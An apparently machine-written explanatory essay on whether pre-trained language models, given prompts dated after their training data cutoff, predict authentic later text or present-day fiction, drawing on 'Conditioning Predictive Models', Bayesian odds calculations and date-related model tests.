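# Do Pre-trained Language Models Predict Text From After Their Data Cutoff?

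## What the training distribution is once the data stops

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train these programs on very large collections of writing, much of it from the internet, and every collection ends on some date. People then use the model for months or years, and they can give it text dated later than anything in its training data. Researchers disagree about whether the model then predicts what people will really write at the later date, or writing from the time of its training data with a later date on it.

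The disagreement grew out of a practical proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which considered asking a model what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in 2050. A good answer would contain insights from later decades. But if the model predicts what somebody today would write under a 2050 date, it will return today's research.

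### How a language model learns to predict text

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a text consists of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, a model q gives it the probability

q(x₁ … xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

so a program that supplies next-token probabilities also supplies a probability for every whole text. To generate text, software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

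Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The training software runs through the data and computes a loss at each token, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one hundredth. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means that the average loss is the same as if the model had split its probability evenly among ten tokens each time.

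Pre-training produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. The base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small model, continues a user's question as it would any other text, according to a University of New Mexico teaching page that compares it with the instruction-following version. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset that may be newer than the pre-training data.

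Theorists describe the goal of pre-training in terms of a training distribution. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines it as the distribution that generates the training documents, and writes p for this distribution and q for the model. The average loss is lowest when q equals p. But a developer has only a finite set of documents, and p is a hypothetical process assumed to have generated them. Treutlein (2022), in *Training goals for large language models*, points out that no amount of data fully specifies such a distribution, because the space of possible texts is too large.

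The training documents fit two descriptions of the process that produced them. If the process is "what people published up to June 2026", a text from 2029 has probability zero. If it is "what this developer's software gathers from the internet", June 2026 is only when the developer stopped sampling, and a text from 2029 may belong to the distribution as much as any other.

### The model as a predictor of a collection procedure

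Hubinger and colleagues propose that the process behind the data is physical. They start from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and others that describes a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. They use "camera" to mean any operation that maps the world to data. For a language model, the camera is the data collection procedure: people write, some of the writing reaches the internet, a program scrapes part of it, filters discard some of that, and a tokeniser splits the rest into tokens. A model that predicts the resulting data well has to capture both the world that people write about and the procedure that selects from their writing.

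Real training data comes from complicated procedures. Anthropic (2026) describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic text from other models, possibly with some user data, all of it deduplicated and classified. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure, which makes it easier to see how selection shapes the distribution. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 percent came from one collection of digitised books from Harvard's library, and the team removed fragments with too many capitals or symbols. A model of this procedure's output should therefore predict mostly books, and fewer newspapers than a model of all English writing before the First World War would.

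A camera delivers its frames in order, so a predictor of cameras always moves from past to future. A language model reads tokens in order within a document, but the next document may be older or newer than the last. Duderstadt and Helm (2026) observe in *A Model of the Language Process* that most large models also train on text without explicit information about time. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the time of collection becomes a hidden variable that the model has to estimate from the names, prices and phrasing in a text. They add that it is unclear whether a model with data only from past times will generalise to future ones.

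Conditioning means narrowing a model's predictions to the cases that fit the text, labels or training supplied. On this account, a prompt is an observation that these tokens occurred in the world and reached the data. The model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the tokens, then predicts the continuation from those states. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday.

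A user can supply evidence about the date in a prompt, but can't establish the date itself. If the prompt contains a document dated 2029, the model has to infer how a document with that date came to exist. A web address or a date in the document's metadata is also only evidence, since somebody may have faked it or entered it wrongly.

Hubinger and colleagues offer all this as a way of thinking about models and do not claim to have found such machinery inside one. They also list rival descriptions, including a loose collection of heuristics. The account is still useful here because it separates the date on a document from the circumstances that produced it.

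### Four dates

For example, a base model might have a data cutoff of 30 June 2026, meaning that its training data includes no text from after that day. A user gives it the top of a newspaper's front page, with the paper's name, the date Saturday 30 June 2029, and a headline about regulators approving a drug that reverses Alzheimer's disease. The model has to write the article, and four dates are relevant to what it should write.

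| Date | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Written date | When somebody wrote the text | The model has to estimate it |
| Claimed date | The date that stands on the text | 30 June 2029 |
| Data cutoff | When collection ended | 30 June 2026 |
| Date of use | When somebody runs the model | Any day after the model's release |

Language models are always used after their training data ends, so the text they process in use is normally from after the cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the specification page for that model, lists a training data cutoff of June 2026, a release date of 1 September 2026, and a retirement date no earlier than 1 September 2027. Its users will therefore write all their prompts at least two months after the cutoff, and some will write prompts more than a year after it.

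The cutoff is less sharp than it looks in the table. A reported cutoff is the date a developer states, while an effective cutoff is the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a given source or topic. Luo and colleagues note that the two differ even for modern models. Anthropic lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

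The date a text claims is usually the date it was written, but people who build models on old text have found many exceptions. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tried to train a model only on text from no later than 31 December 1930. Later text got into the training data anyway, because some modern documents had the wrong date in their metadata and some old books included introductions and footnotes that editors had added decades later. As a result, the model learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, donor notes and web addresses from their books for the same reason. In all these cases the text was written after its claimed date, whereas text on the newspaper page may have been written before its claimed date.

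### Why the training loss does not settle the question

Suppose first that a developer attaches a date label to every training document, a marker that truthfully states when somebody wrote it. The probability of a labelled document then splits into two factors:

p(text, date) = p(date) × p(text | date).

The factor p(date) is the share of the training distribution that comes from a given date, and p(text | date) describes how texts from that date read. A model q has to learn both. The amount by which its average loss exceeds the lowest possible value is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it splits in the same way:

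excess loss = KL[ p(date) ‖ q(date) ] + Σ p(d) × KL[ p(text | d) ‖ q(text | d) ],

where the sum runs over all dates d.

Now let d be 30 June 2029. Collection ended three years earlier, so p(d) is zero. The first term still penalises any probability that q assigns to dates after the cutoff, because it leaves less for the dates that do occur. Assigning a total probability of ε to those later dates adds −ln(1 − ε) to the loss per document, which is about ε when ε is small. Training therefore pushes q(date) towards zero after the cutoff, but only weakly. An ε of one percent adds 0.01 to the loss per document, while a document of a thousand tokens at a loss of 2 per token has a total loss of 2,000.

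The second term multiplies the model's error on each date by p(d), which is zero for 2029. The model could follow the label "30 June 2029" with a careful projection of the next three years, the news of June 2026 or unrelated text, and its training loss would be the same. Two models that make the same predictions on every document up to the cutoff can therefore make entirely different predictions for later dates.

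A model can assign almost no probability to text dated after its cutoff and still extrapolate past it. For example, it may give the label "30 June 2029" a probability of one in a billion. Once a user has typed that label, its low probability no longer affects the prediction, because the network computes the next token from the tokens before it, however improbable they were. Similarly, a historian who is certain that Napoleon lost at Waterloo can still say a good deal about what would have followed a victory.

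Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated the same gap in a setting small enough to inspect. They trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts like "abaa", which break the order rule and so have probability zero in training. Its completions still balanced the counts in 43.7 percent of cases. They gave two other models additional training on such prompts, one with helpful examples and the other with poisoned ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of balanced completions differed widely.

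Reizinger and colleagues attribute a model's behaviour on prompts with zero probability in the training distribution to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They also proved that when prompts have tiny rather than zero probability, a model can be arbitrarily close to the training distribution and still lack an ability that the distribution has, in their case the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. A few stray documents from after the cutoff would therefore not be enough to determine how a model behaves on text from that period. The experiment with a's and b's is evidence that loss cannot determine this behaviour either, but it is very weak evidence about how a model of web text behaves, because news is very different from a two-letter grammar.

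The argument needs an amendment for ordinary web text, which has no reliable date labels. Every training document was written before the cutoff, but some have a claimed date after it, including short stories, forecasts, mock-ups and misprints. The model learns something about how such documents continue, but only from authors writing before the cutoff. Treutlein concludes that if "2030" merely appears in the prompt, nothing distinguishes the text from one by a present-day author pretending to live in the future. A commenter on the essay searched the forum LessWrong for such pretence and quickly found a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future". The commenter asked why a model should produce anything other than the most likely continuation from a distribution that "already contains people pretending to be from the future".

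That objection is strongest for prompts that look like the game. A front page that matches a real newspaper in every detail is a harder case, because the training data probably contains very few such pages dated after the cutoff. If the page is dated June 2029, two regularities in the data conflict. Documents dated after the cutoff are pretence or error, but pages from this newspaper report the events of the date printed at the top. Both regularities hold almost without exception up to June 2026, and the loss does little to determine which of them should carry over to the 2029 page.

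### Three readings of the front page

The model's continuation depends on where the page came from, and at least three explanations are open.

On one reading, a journalist really wrote the page in June 2029, and a later round of data collection included it. The model should then continue the page with its best estimate of the news in 2029. By then the drug has gone through trials that had not begun in 2026, other politicians may hold office, and prices have risen. A well-calibrated estimate would spread probability over many possible versions of these events.

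The page may instead come from a counterfactual present, an imagined version of the world at the time of the cutoff in which the prompt's text exists. In this version, regulators approved the drug in mid-2026. This requires a breakthrough that nobody noticed in the real 2026 and some reason for the odd date, but the rest of the world is unchanged. The article quotes the officials of 2026 and mentions the events of that summer.

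The page could also be fiction, written before the cutoff by a novelist, a satirist or an advertising agency, or its date could be a misprint. A satirical page would continue with jokes, and a misdated one with ordinary news from the intended year, although the headline about the drug makes a simple misprint less likely.

In the last two readings, the page was written before the cutoff, and one reading easily leads to the other. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a model continues a prompt about the future as a present-day document that fits it, the result is very likely to be fiction. They also describe the less obvious possibility that someone typed the page as a prompt to get a prediction from a model, which is the case in this example. A model that continues the page on that basis might write a longer prompt.

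More context changes how likely each of these explanations is. A page with the correct weekday, a plausible price and several unrelated stories looks less like satire, though a careful forger could include all of these details.

### The question and three views on it

One formula collects the pieces. Write w for the written date that the model in effect assigns to the prompt. Its prediction is then a weighted sum over all possible values of w:

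q(continuation | prompt) = Σ q(w | prompt) × q(continuation | prompt, w).

Given a prompt with a claimed date after the cutoff, a model predicts text from after its cutoff, in the sense used here, if q(w | prompt) puts substantial weight on dates after the cutoff and the model's predictions for those dates reflect how the world would have changed, rather than repeating the last state it has data on.

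A backtest, which tests forecasting on events whose outcomes the tester already knows, measures how often a model is right. That is separate from whether the model is predicting text from a later date. A model may be predicting text from 2029 but doing it badly, and its output can look just like that of a model that isn't predicting 2029 at all. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the talkie model describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. That may be a poor forecast over 96 years or a description of 1930 with a new date, and we can't tell which from this output alone.

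Researchers' arguments support three views:

- The model predicts only an altered present: all its data came from before the cutoff, so the best explanation of a later date is a present-day text that carries one. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that this was mostly true of the models of early 2023.
- The model's uncertainty about its cutoff lets later text in: nothing in the data states exactly when collection stopped, and developers do fine-tune models on newer text, so some weight stays on authentic later documents and a suitable prompt can raise it.
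- The model has no single belief on the matter: what it treats as the present depends on how one asks, as when van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that base models' verb tenses place the present close to the cutoff while their direct statements of the year do not.

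## The argument that models predict only an altered present

Hubinger and colleagues explained this view by contrasting two ways a model could handle an improbable prompt, such as the opening of a paper that solves the AI alignment problem (how to get AI systems to reliably do what people intend). The model could place the paper in whatever year makes it most probable, perhaps decades ahead, and infer how the world reached that point. Or it could always place the paper in the present and alter the present to fit, however improbable the result. They doubted that a model with no later text in its training data would place a prompt in the future unless its developers trained it to, for example with date labels.

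### A strict time bound

The argument depends on what the model has learned about how its data is collected. Suppose a model with a cutoff of June 2026 has learned that the procedure never gathers text from after that month. The opening of the paper then has two possible explanations. One is that someone solved alignment by June 2026, which is improbable. The other is that someone solves it in 2040. That is easier to believe as history, but the procedure could not have collected a text from 2040. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a model might assign a higher probability to somebody having somehow produced the solution now.

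Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the word "never". Let L mean that someone wrote the prompt's text after the cutoff and it still reached the data, and let N mean that someone wrote it before the cutoff. Then

q(L | prompt) / q(N | prompt) = [q(L) / q(N)] × [q(prompt | L) / q(prompt | N)].

The first ratio on the right is the model's estimate of how common later documents are in the data, relative to present ones. The second is how many times as probable the prompt is in a later document as in a present one. If the first ratio is one in a hundred and the second is 10,000 for the opening of the paper, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a later date. If q(L) is exactly zero, the odds are zero however detailed the prompt is.

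Such a model must still produce a text, so it writes what would follow the prompt in the most likely version of the present where that prompt could exist. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives the example of a model that is asked for a lot of paperclips and describes someone going to a store to buy them, because conditioning favours likely outcomes over impressive ones. For a paper titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the most likely such present is one in which the paper contains no solution. Hubinger and colleagues gave this title to text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fine-tuned with human feedback, and its output began with regret that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution, which a present-day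 document could easily do without containing one.

If the view is right, some ambitious uses of language models won't work. Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) proposed a prompt in which humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in 2000 and spends 2 percent of GDP on alignment for two thousand years. In the year 4000 researchers publish a textbook with the solution, which others spend a century checking. The prompt ends where the textbook begins, so that the model will write it. But a model with a strict time bound can only attribute this text to someone alive today, most likely a science fiction writer or a researcher trying out a prompt, neither of whom knows what the textbook would contain. Jermyn assumed that the model stays accurate whatever the prompt, and conceded that most of the exciting uses become much less plausible without that assumption.

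Learning where its data ends can help a model predict its training text. In a footnote to an Alignment Forum post, Hubinger (evhub) lists modelling the data curation process among the things that could improve next-token prediction. For example, if a model's data stops in June 2026 and a web page ends with "© 202", the next digit is almost never 7, 8 or 9, so the model predicts better by giving those digits very little probability. The improvement on any one page is tiny, but such lines are very common.

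How strictly the data supports a date cutoff depends on how the developer imposed it. Nobody can scrape a web page before it exists, so a crawl that stops in June 2026 contains no text from July. Levine and colleagues had to separate old text from modern text in archives that held both, and they missed some text from after 1930. A model that captured these procedures perfectly would rule out text from after the cutoff in the crawl, but would assign it some probability in the archives.

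### The evidence from fiction

A model that has learned nothing about scraping could still learn to make the same predictions from its training documents alone. Every training text that claimed a date after the cutoff was fiction, speculation or error, so generalising from the data supports treating the next such text the same way.

Adding detail to the prompt is of limited help. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious work or of an April Fools' post. They suggest adding observations that exclude the joke: the textbook is online on several days, it did not go up on 1 April, other sources have published technical analyses of it, and alignment researchers have signed endorsements cryptographically. These details make a hoax less likely, but a novelist could describe them too. If the only possible authors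 are people writing today, better evidence only makes it more likely that the text comes from a more thorough one.

The same data also contains evidence against treating later dates as a sign of fiction, because every past year was once in the future. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published in 1949, the hero starts a diary on 4 April 1984. Surviving newspapers from that month look nothing like the novel. A model can learn from many such cases how authentic text from a given year differs from what earlier writers imagined about that year. A realistic front page dated June 2029 resembles the newspapers more than the novel.

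This weakens the argument from fiction but does not refute it. If a model were trained on documents in chronological order, with novels set in 1984 long before newspapers from 1984, the rule that later dates mean fiction would fail repeatedly during training. But ordinary pre-training mixes documents of all ages, so the cutoff stays fixed throughout training and the rule always holds for dates after it.

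### Unobserved or impossible?

All this evidence shows that authentic later text is missing from the data, but the strict bound requires that such text could never have been there.

Some statements of the view overlook this difference. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes the distribution behind the training text as representing "the world as it is now", and says that a model's outputs can be expected to stay close to that world. But the post's own example is the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes, and it says a powerful model would account for the changes in society between now and then. Any forecaster has only information up to the present, so a model's lack of later data can't by itself confine its predictions to the present.

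Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence from missing text is. After n trials without a success, the rule puts the probability of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2), if every success rate was equally credible at the outset. Suppose a model's data held ten million documents with claimed dates after the cutoff, all of them fiction, speculation or error. By this rule, the next one has about a one in ten million chance of being authentic. Because that probability is very small but not zero, a prompt can supply enough evidence to outweigh it.

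The rule probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the trials as independent. The ten million documents all lack authenticity for the same reason, which is that the developer stopped collecting when it did, so they are closer to one observation than to ten million. Someone who has read every newspaper up to this morning's has never seen tomorrow's paper, but still expects a pile collected next week to include it.

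Levine and colleagues measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to talkie, their model of text from before 1931. The average surprise, in bits per byte of text, rose for events after the cutoff, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This result doesn't show whether talkie treats later text as impossible, because a language model gives every text some probability and can give a sentence about 1965 the same probability whether it treats the sentence as news or as fantasy.

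So the strict bound does not follow from the data, but a weaker version of the view can do without it. Let F stand for documents that somebody wrote before the cutoff and that the model cannot tell from authentic later ones. These forgeries are part of N, and q(prompt | F) equals q(prompt | L) by definition. Substituting this into Bayes' rule gives an upper limit:

q(L | prompt) / q(N | prompt) ≤ q(L) / q(F),

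where q(F) is the share of documents that are such forgeries. A detailed prompt can eliminate the clumsy fakes. It can't eliminate a forger whose guesses about 2029 are as good as the model's, because the model has no facts from 2029 to check them against. What remains is a comparison between two rare things, authentic later text and skilful imitations of it, and the imitations include pages that people typed as prompts to get a forecast. If the imitations are more common, the altered present wins even though later text is possible.

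This may hardly matter for the newspaper page, because a model that continues the page as a careful forecaster in 2026 would have written it still produces a forecast. It matters a great deal for Jermyn's textbook, because nobody alive today could forge the contents.

### The tests on GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues supported their guess about the models of early 2023 with a few informal tests. GPT-3.5 seemed to write as a person of that time, even when explicitly told not to. For instance, it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present when it was supposed to write from a later date.

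They also asked text-davinci-002, another fine-tuned OpenAI model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when the articles had no obvious clues to their year. Its answers were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it again when the date was 2100. It also accepted an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections in odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and one about snow in New York in July.

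The researchers concluded only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction, and they called for more study. The paper originally had an example with a future date where it now has the "ARC Technical Report" prompt. The researchers removed that example after further tests convinced them that the effect of the date "wasn't clearly real".

The "today" test and the authenticity test point to different explanations. A novelist who sets a story in 2050 uses "today" to mean a day in 2050, so a model that continues later-dated prompts as fiction should normally use the word correctly. GPT-3.5's mistake looks more like what an essayist would write about 2050 in 2022. Even a model that uses the word correctly may be writing fiction.

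In the authenticity test, "inauthentic" was often the right answer because the test changed the dates on articles. Even a model fully open to text from 2050 should be suspicious of 2050 news that reads exactly like news from 2022. The effect of the date is some evidence that the model treated later text differently. But a strict time bound would exclude 2100 as firmly as 2050, and a model that accepts snow in July is not a careful judge of authenticity.

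OpenAI had also fine-tuned both models, so their answers may reflect how they were trained to respond to questions about dates. Later models show that answers to direct questions can be misleading. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates where a model's knowledge ends, found that Grok-4 gives November 2023 as its cutoff. The benchmark's estimate was late 2024, which matches the November 2024 cutoff stated by xAI, Grok-4's developer.

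The argument is about base models, but Hubinger and colleagues had almost no evidence from such models. They tried some of their alignment prompts on the base model davinci, always selecting the most probable token, and the output was mostly repetition and memorised text.

### Later evidence

No one seems to have published a repeat of the authenticity test on base models. The nearest successor to the "today" test is by van Adrichem and colleagues, who gave models prompts such as "In 2015 there" and recorded whether the next word was in the past tense or in the present or future. In 13 base models, the year at which the next word switched from the past tense to the present or future was on average only ten months from the data cutoff.

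They then told fine-tuned models what year it was, testing 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. One small model, trained to use such statements, named the target year correctly in 94.6 percent of cases but switched verb tenses at that year in only 1.7 percent. When told it was 2041, the model switched tenses at 2024, much as GPT-3.5 had kept "today" in the present. Most larger models also failed. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, switched tenses at the right year in 53.3 percent of cases.

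However, the same small model still switched tenses at 2022 when told that it was 1988. That doesn't imply that it treats text from 1988 as impossible. The switch stays near the cutoff whether the stated date is earlier or later, so its failure to move forward tells us little about how the model treats later text in particular. GPT-3.5 may have had the same general difficulty writing from any other date, which a comparison with past dates would have helped to test.

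Predictions about past dates can be compared with authentic text. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, distinguishes text that sounds too modern or too archaic for its period from text that sounds like a language model. The researchers trained a classifier to detect the second kind, using 29,000 authentic passages and imitations by many models. It was right about 90 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data. They advise against giving much weight to a model's score from this classifier, because fine-tuning seems to improve it rather easily. The distinction is still useful for the older tests, since a text meant to sound like 2050 may fail only because it sounds like GPT-3.5.

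A better authenticity test could borrow its design from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which measured how well models separate real things from fictional ones. The researchers asked in several wordings whether a thing was real or fictional, started the answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

p = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)].

They matched every fictional thing to a real counterpart, such as an invented mineral to a real one, so that the topic could not explain the difference. For invented things, the average gap in p was 0.938 in the original model. Training on documents that confidently described nonexistent things reduced the gap to 0.620 with one method, although the model remained just as confident about real things. Further training can therefore change such judgements considerably, which is another reason to run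 the test on base models. The test needs only next-word probabilities, so it works even though base models can't follow instructions.

For dates, one could pair real news articles written after a model's cutoff with forgeries that carry the same dates, and do the same with articles from before the cutoff. A model that treats later text as impossible should give low values to both the real and the forged later articles, but still separate real from forged among the older ones.

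## The argument that an uncertain cutoff admits later text

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of early 2023 mostly predicted an altered present, but the same part of their paper gives an argument for the opposite view. Pre-training data usually includes articles from many dates, so a model has little reason to treat the addition of later articles as implausible. A model's estimate of when its data collection stopped must also be somewhat uncertain. And developers can fine-tune a finished model on newer text, which rewards the model for predicting that text too.

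An earlier post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, assumed without any such argument that a model generalises to futures consistent with its training data. In this 2022 sequel to the post about the two-thousand-year research programme, Jermyn was more worried about altered pasts. A model asked about a world without the industrial revolution might still include aeroplanes, because they are so prominent in its data. The post therefore allowed prompts to describe only observations from after the end of the training set, and its simplest proposal was to ask for the Alignment Forum as it will be in five years. The assumption was natural there, because Jermyn's imagined model had learned to predict later observations from earlier ones. It needs support for a language model, which normally trains on documents of all ages in mixed order.

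### Why a model would be unsure where its data ends

Training documents rarely include the date when the developer stopped collecting text. A model has to infer it from how the amount and content of text change towards the end of the corpus. That change is gradual, because people keep writing about a month's events for years afterwards. A corpus that stops in June 2026 contains two years of follow-up reports and encyclopedia edits about the events of June 2024, but at most a few weeks' worth about the events of June 2026. Coverage of the last months is therefore sparse, and it is hard to tell from the text alone exactly when it ends.

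The sources in a corpus also end at different dates. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles that people wrote and solved online, takes its puzzles from a quarterly data dump. A corpus that includes such a dump can lack almost three months of posts from one website but include last week's posts from another.

A model's training data may also run later than its developer's stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that the stated date may cover only pre-training, while preference data collected from users afterwards carries a little information about later events. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added a system prompt (a standing instruction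 that precedes the user's question) giving the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, although the meeting was not announced until 8 November. They concede that the model may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. They still advise anyone who tests forecasts to leave a gap of a few months after the stated date.

### Why fine-tuning makes later text expected

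Uncertainty about the cutoff admits text only from the months around it, but the argument about fine-tuning admits later text too. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that developers pre-train on data from 2021 and then fine-tune on real data from 2022. They regard this kind of fine-tuning as essentially continuous with pre-training. If the distribution the model predicts includes whatever developers will train it on next, it includes text from 2022 even though the pre-training corpus contained none.

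Pre-training can't reward a model for anticipating this, because the articles from 2022 arrive only after pre-training is over. A model that expected them will then have a lower loss on the first few batches than one that had ruled them out. Before then, the expectation could only come from documents that describe how developers work, or be a by-product of how the model handles dates in general.

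AI companies are known to keep collecting training text after a model's cutoff. *LLMLagBench* lists Anthropic's stated cutoffs as August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus and January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Puzzling-Bench* tested nine more recent models, six with stated cutoffs of April 2026 or earlier and three, including Claude Opus 5.5, with stated cutoffs of June 2026. Anthropic therefore collected text from up to 34 months after Claude 3 Opus's cutoff, but used it to train other models.

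Whether Claude 3 Opus would predict later text depends on how it models the source of its data. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a model would include a future website in the distribution it predicts if later rounds of collection would gather that website. Their descriptions of a model with a fixed, physical camera imply different answers. In one passage, such a model predicts what its cameras will see in the future, provided they continue to exist. In another, the example of a camera is whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022, which excludes anything from 2023. A corpus that ends in 2022 fits both descriptions equally well. The paper also considers a general inductor, which weighs every possible hypothesis about the source of its data by Bayes' rule. Such a model would keep both descriptions and mix their predictions.

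The kind of fine-tuning matters as well. Developers often select fine-tuning data because it earns a high reward, and Hubinger and colleagues note that no clear camera corresponds to data selected this way. If a model predicts that it will be trained further on selected chat replies, that is a reason for it to predict later chat replies, but a much weaker reason to predict newspaper text from 2029.

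### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how far each of these considerations reaches. Take a document that claims a date d after the cutoff. It may be authentic, which requires that collection went on until d or later. Otherwise it is falsely dated, which here covers fiction, speculation and misprints. Let r be the amount of authentic text that the procedure gathers for each month it runs, and let f be the amount of falsely dated text in the data for each month of claimed date. Then

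odds of authentic to falsely dated text = r × P(cutoff ≥ d) : f,

where P(cutoff ≥ d) is the probability, on the model's estimate, that collection lasted at least until d. These are the odds q(L) / q(N) from Bayes' rule, restricted to documents that claim the date d.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose authentic text is 1,000 times as common as falsely dated text, so that r/f = 1,000, and the model's estimate of its cutoff is a normal distribution centred on December 2023 with a standard deviation of four months. June 2024 is six months, or 1.5 standard deviations, after the centre, and 6.7 percent of the distribution lies beyond it. The odds are therefore 1,000 × 0.067, or 67 to 1, in favour of authentic text. December 2025 is six standard deviations after the centre. The probability that collection lasted that long is about one in a billion, so the odds are a million to one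 in favour of falsely dated text.

If there is also a 2 percent chance that collection continued, or that the developer will fine-tune the model on newer text, and half of these continuations reach December 2025, P(cutoff ≥ d) rises to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. That is ten million times its earlier value, and the odds return to 10 to 1 in favour of authentic text. The same 2 percent chance has much less effect for 2050. If only one continuation in 10,000 lasts that long, P(cutoff ≥ d) is 0.000002, and the odds are 500 to 1 in favour of falsely dated text.

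| Claimed date | Assumption about collection | P(cutoff ≥ d) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Four-month spread only | 0.067 | 67 to 1 for authentic |
| December 2024 | Four-month spread only | 0.0013 | 1.3 to 1 for authentic |
| June 2025 | Four-month spread only | 0.000003 | About 300 to 1 for falsely dated |
| December 2025 | Four-month spread only | 0.000000001 | A million to 1 for falsely dated |
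| December 2025 | 2 percent chance of continuation, half reach the date | 0.01 | 10 to 1 for authentic |
| 2050 | 2 percent chance of continuation, one in 10,000 reaches the date | 0.000002 | 500 to 1 for falsely dated |

Ordinary uncertainty about the cutoff therefore allows for months of later text, while a belief that collection continued allows for years. With the four-month spread alone, text dated a little over 12 months after December 2023 is equally likely to be authentic or falsely dated. If authentic text were a million times as common as falsely dated text, instead of a thousand times, that point would move only to 19 months, because the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply.

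When continuation is possible, the odds are proportional to its probability. A 0.2 percent chance of continuation would be enough for even odds at December 2025. For a request like Jermyn's, which asks for a website five years ahead, one in 20 continuations would have to last five years.

Ordinary uncertainty about the cutoff admits text from the months just after it, where the question matters least because a good imitation of a page from six months ahead differs little from an authentic one. For a page from the Alignment Forum in 2050, the answer depends entirely on continuation.

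The model's prediction is a weighted sum over the possible origins of the page, so at odds of 10 to 1 that the page is authentic, about one in eleven sampled continuations would begin as falsely dated text. Each sample then tends to continue as the kind of text it began as, because the sampled sentences become part of the text that the model is continuing. If the first sampled sentence contains a joke, for example, the odds for the rest of that sample move sharply towards satire.

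### What the prompt can add

So far, the calculation has used no information about the document except its date. Further details multiply the odds of authenticity by how many times more probable they are in authentic text than in falsely dated text. Suppose a front page dated 2050 has the correct weekday, a plausible price and a set of unrelated local stories, and each of these details is ten times as common in authentic pages as in falsely dated ones. If the three details were independent, they would multiply the odds by 1,000, from 500 to 1 against authenticity to 2 to 1 in favour.

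These details are not independent, though, because a forger who looks up the weekday will probably also think about the price. Skilled imitations also limit how much the combined details can improve the odds. If they make up one in 1,000 falsely dated texts, no prompt can improve the odds by more than a factor of 1,000. For 2050, the best possible prompt then raises the odds to 2 to 1. For December 2025, if there is no chance that data collection continued, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 against authentic text. In that case the user would need to change the model's estimate of how long collection lasted, because a more realistic page would not be enough.

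The limit on how much a prompt can raise the odds that a text is authentic will probably fall as people use language models more. Hubinger and colleagues expect training data to include prompts paired with their outputs, and some of those prompts will be realistic pages with later dates. If skilled imitations make up one in 50 falsely dated texts, a prompt dated 2050 can reduce the odds against authenticity from 500:1 to 10:1 at most.

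One possible response, suggested by Hubinger and colleagues, is to train a second model to judge whether a text is a genuine observation or a prompt, and to use only prompts that pass as genuine. They doubt that this can work reliably, because some facts are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a test of code-breaking. Anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, but finding them is far harder. An authentic page from 2050 might print the factors, which a user in 2026 can't supply. The user can leave such facts out, and a good predictor should then fill the gap with its best guess. But the absence of the facts that are hardest to fake is also a sign that the page is made up.

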